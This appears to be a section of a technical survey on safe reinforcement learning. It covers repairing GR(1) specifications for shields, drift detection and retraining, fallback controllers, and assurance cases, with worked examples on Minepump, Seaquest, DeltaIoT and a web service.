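Sometimes the logical rules are wrong, not just the numbers. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses specifications whose guarantees depend on assumptions about the environment. Its first test is Minepump, a simulated mine where the pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

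Their system, RepairRL, then works in four steps:

1. A checker detects the failed assumption and pauses the learner.
2. A logic-based learning program weakens the assumption until it fits what happened.
3. A second program checks whether some controller can still keep all the guarantees.
4. If none can, the learning program weakens a guarantee as well. The second program then computes a new shield.

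After the repair, the pump in the mine has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. The repaired shield satisfied the repaired rules in every test, while a shield with both original rules failed every time. But the repaired rules allow the water to stay high as long as methane is present. To guarantee that the water eventually falls, Georgescu and colleagues had to add an assumption that methane repeatedly clears for two steps in a row.

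The second test uses the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. In the altered game, oxygen runs out twice as fast once it falls to a certain level. The repair kept the rule that the submarine never runs out of oxygen, but weakened some of the goals for reaching divers. Shields with the old oxygen model succeeded in at most 1% of tests, while the adaptive shield always succeeded.

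RepairRL needs a finite list of true-or-false conditions and a correct way to read them from the system's state. Its theorem covers the new specification but not the time between the violation and the repair, when the old guarantees may already have failed. The operator of a web service cannot weaken a service-level agreement without the customers' consent.

### Detecting drift and retraining the learner

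*Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) leaves the rules unchanged and updates the learner. It adds a layer above the managing system to compare recent inputs with those from each known situation every 20 cycles, or about every three hours on DeltaIoT. If the inputs match none of the known situations, the layer records a new one and retrains the learner for it.

In a simulation with sudden radio interference, an ordinary incremental learner's median packet loss rose from 6.2% to 19.6%. The learner with the extra layer lost 2.7 percentage points more than the 8.8% that a controller would have lost if it knew the true quality of every option. Retraining on all past data in every cycle worked as well as adding the layer, but after about 6,500 cycles it would have taken longer than the time available for a decision.

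The layer may need help from a human operator. In a simulated gas-delivery system with ageing sensors, an operator checked the labels of the most uncertain readings from each new situation. Average classification accuracy was 88%, compared with 77% for a learner that retrained without the layer. When new classes of outcomes appeared on DeltaIoT, Gheibi and Weyns found that an operator needed to rank them by preference after they were detected. Mean packet loss was 38% without the ranking and 18% with it. A program acted as the operator in this experiment, so the figures do not account for the time a person would need to respond.

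These experiments show that a system can recover from certain changes, but they do not prove a limit on how badly it performs before then. The retrained learner also needs new tests and proofs, and a verifier that checks its choices needs a model that reflects the change.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

If an assumption fails and no repair is ready, a simpler controller can take over. Georgescu and colleagues trace shields back to an earlier form of this idea, the *simplex architecture*, in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one. The arrangement works only if the fallback controller can still reach a safe state when it takes over.

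Suppose the web service's fallback is to run all 20 servers, and 1,700 requests arrive each second while a faulty learned controller keeps only 12 running. The queue grows by 500 requests a second. If the fallback takes over after d minutes, the new servers start two minutes later and shorten the queue by 300 requests a second. The service violates its target until the queue is empty, for a total of

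(d + 2) × (1 + 500/300) minutes

The fallback must take over within about 14 minutes to stay within the 43.2-minute limit, even if the month has had no other violations. Every demand bound fails in this scenario, so a monitor that waits for two failures in a row raises the alarm after 10 minutes, and the violation lasts 32 minutes. A monitor that waits for three raises it after 15 minutes, and the violation lasts 45 minutes, which breaks the agreement even though the fallback works as intended.

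The shields of Feng and colleagues require a proof that a permitted action exists in every state the shield treats as safe. For the train, this action is full braking. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) has no such proof, because its fallback is itself a learned policy. The system uses adaptive conformal inference to decide when to switch to the fallback, and it switches earlier after repeated prediction errors. Huriot and colleagues prove a limit on how often, in the long run, the *predicted* safety level is too optimistic. They call this a soft guarantee, and it does not show that the fallback prevents accidents.

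### Recording which promise rests on which evidence

When an assumption fails, the operator needs to know which promises depended on it. An *assurance case* records this as a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe AMLAS-RL, a method for building such a case in six stages:

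1. Define the system's safety requirements and operating conditions.
2. Translate them into requirements for the learner.
3. Plan the training, the internal tests and an independent verification.
4. Train and test the policy.
5. Have a separate team verify it.
6. Test it within the complete system and log its errors.

If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In general tests, it reached the goal in 60.8% of missions and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. When it started near an obstacle, the figures were 57.6% and 23.5 steps, which missed both requirements, so the developers returned to the planning stage.

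Writing down the links between claims and evidence also makes weak links easier to find. The vehicle's developers accepted its policy after it succeeded in 60.2% of 1,000 trials, but at 95% confidence this shows only that the success rate is at least about 58%, which is below the required 60%. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the test results give the average number of steps. The published formulas for the model checker also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As written, the first formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions, though the reported results match the intended meaning.

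A case written before deployment can become outdated while the system runs. Imrie and colleagues cite Bragg and Habli, who argue that assurance for reinforcement learning should be *dynamic*, with continuous monitoring. For the web service, the case could link the promise of sufficient capacity to the shield's proof, and the proof to a monitor of how fast traffic rises. If traffic rose by more than 300 requests a second in seven minutes, the managing system would mark that promise as unsupported, start the fallback and alert the operator. The rule against ordering a reduction below two servers would still be supported, because its proof makes no assumption about traffic.
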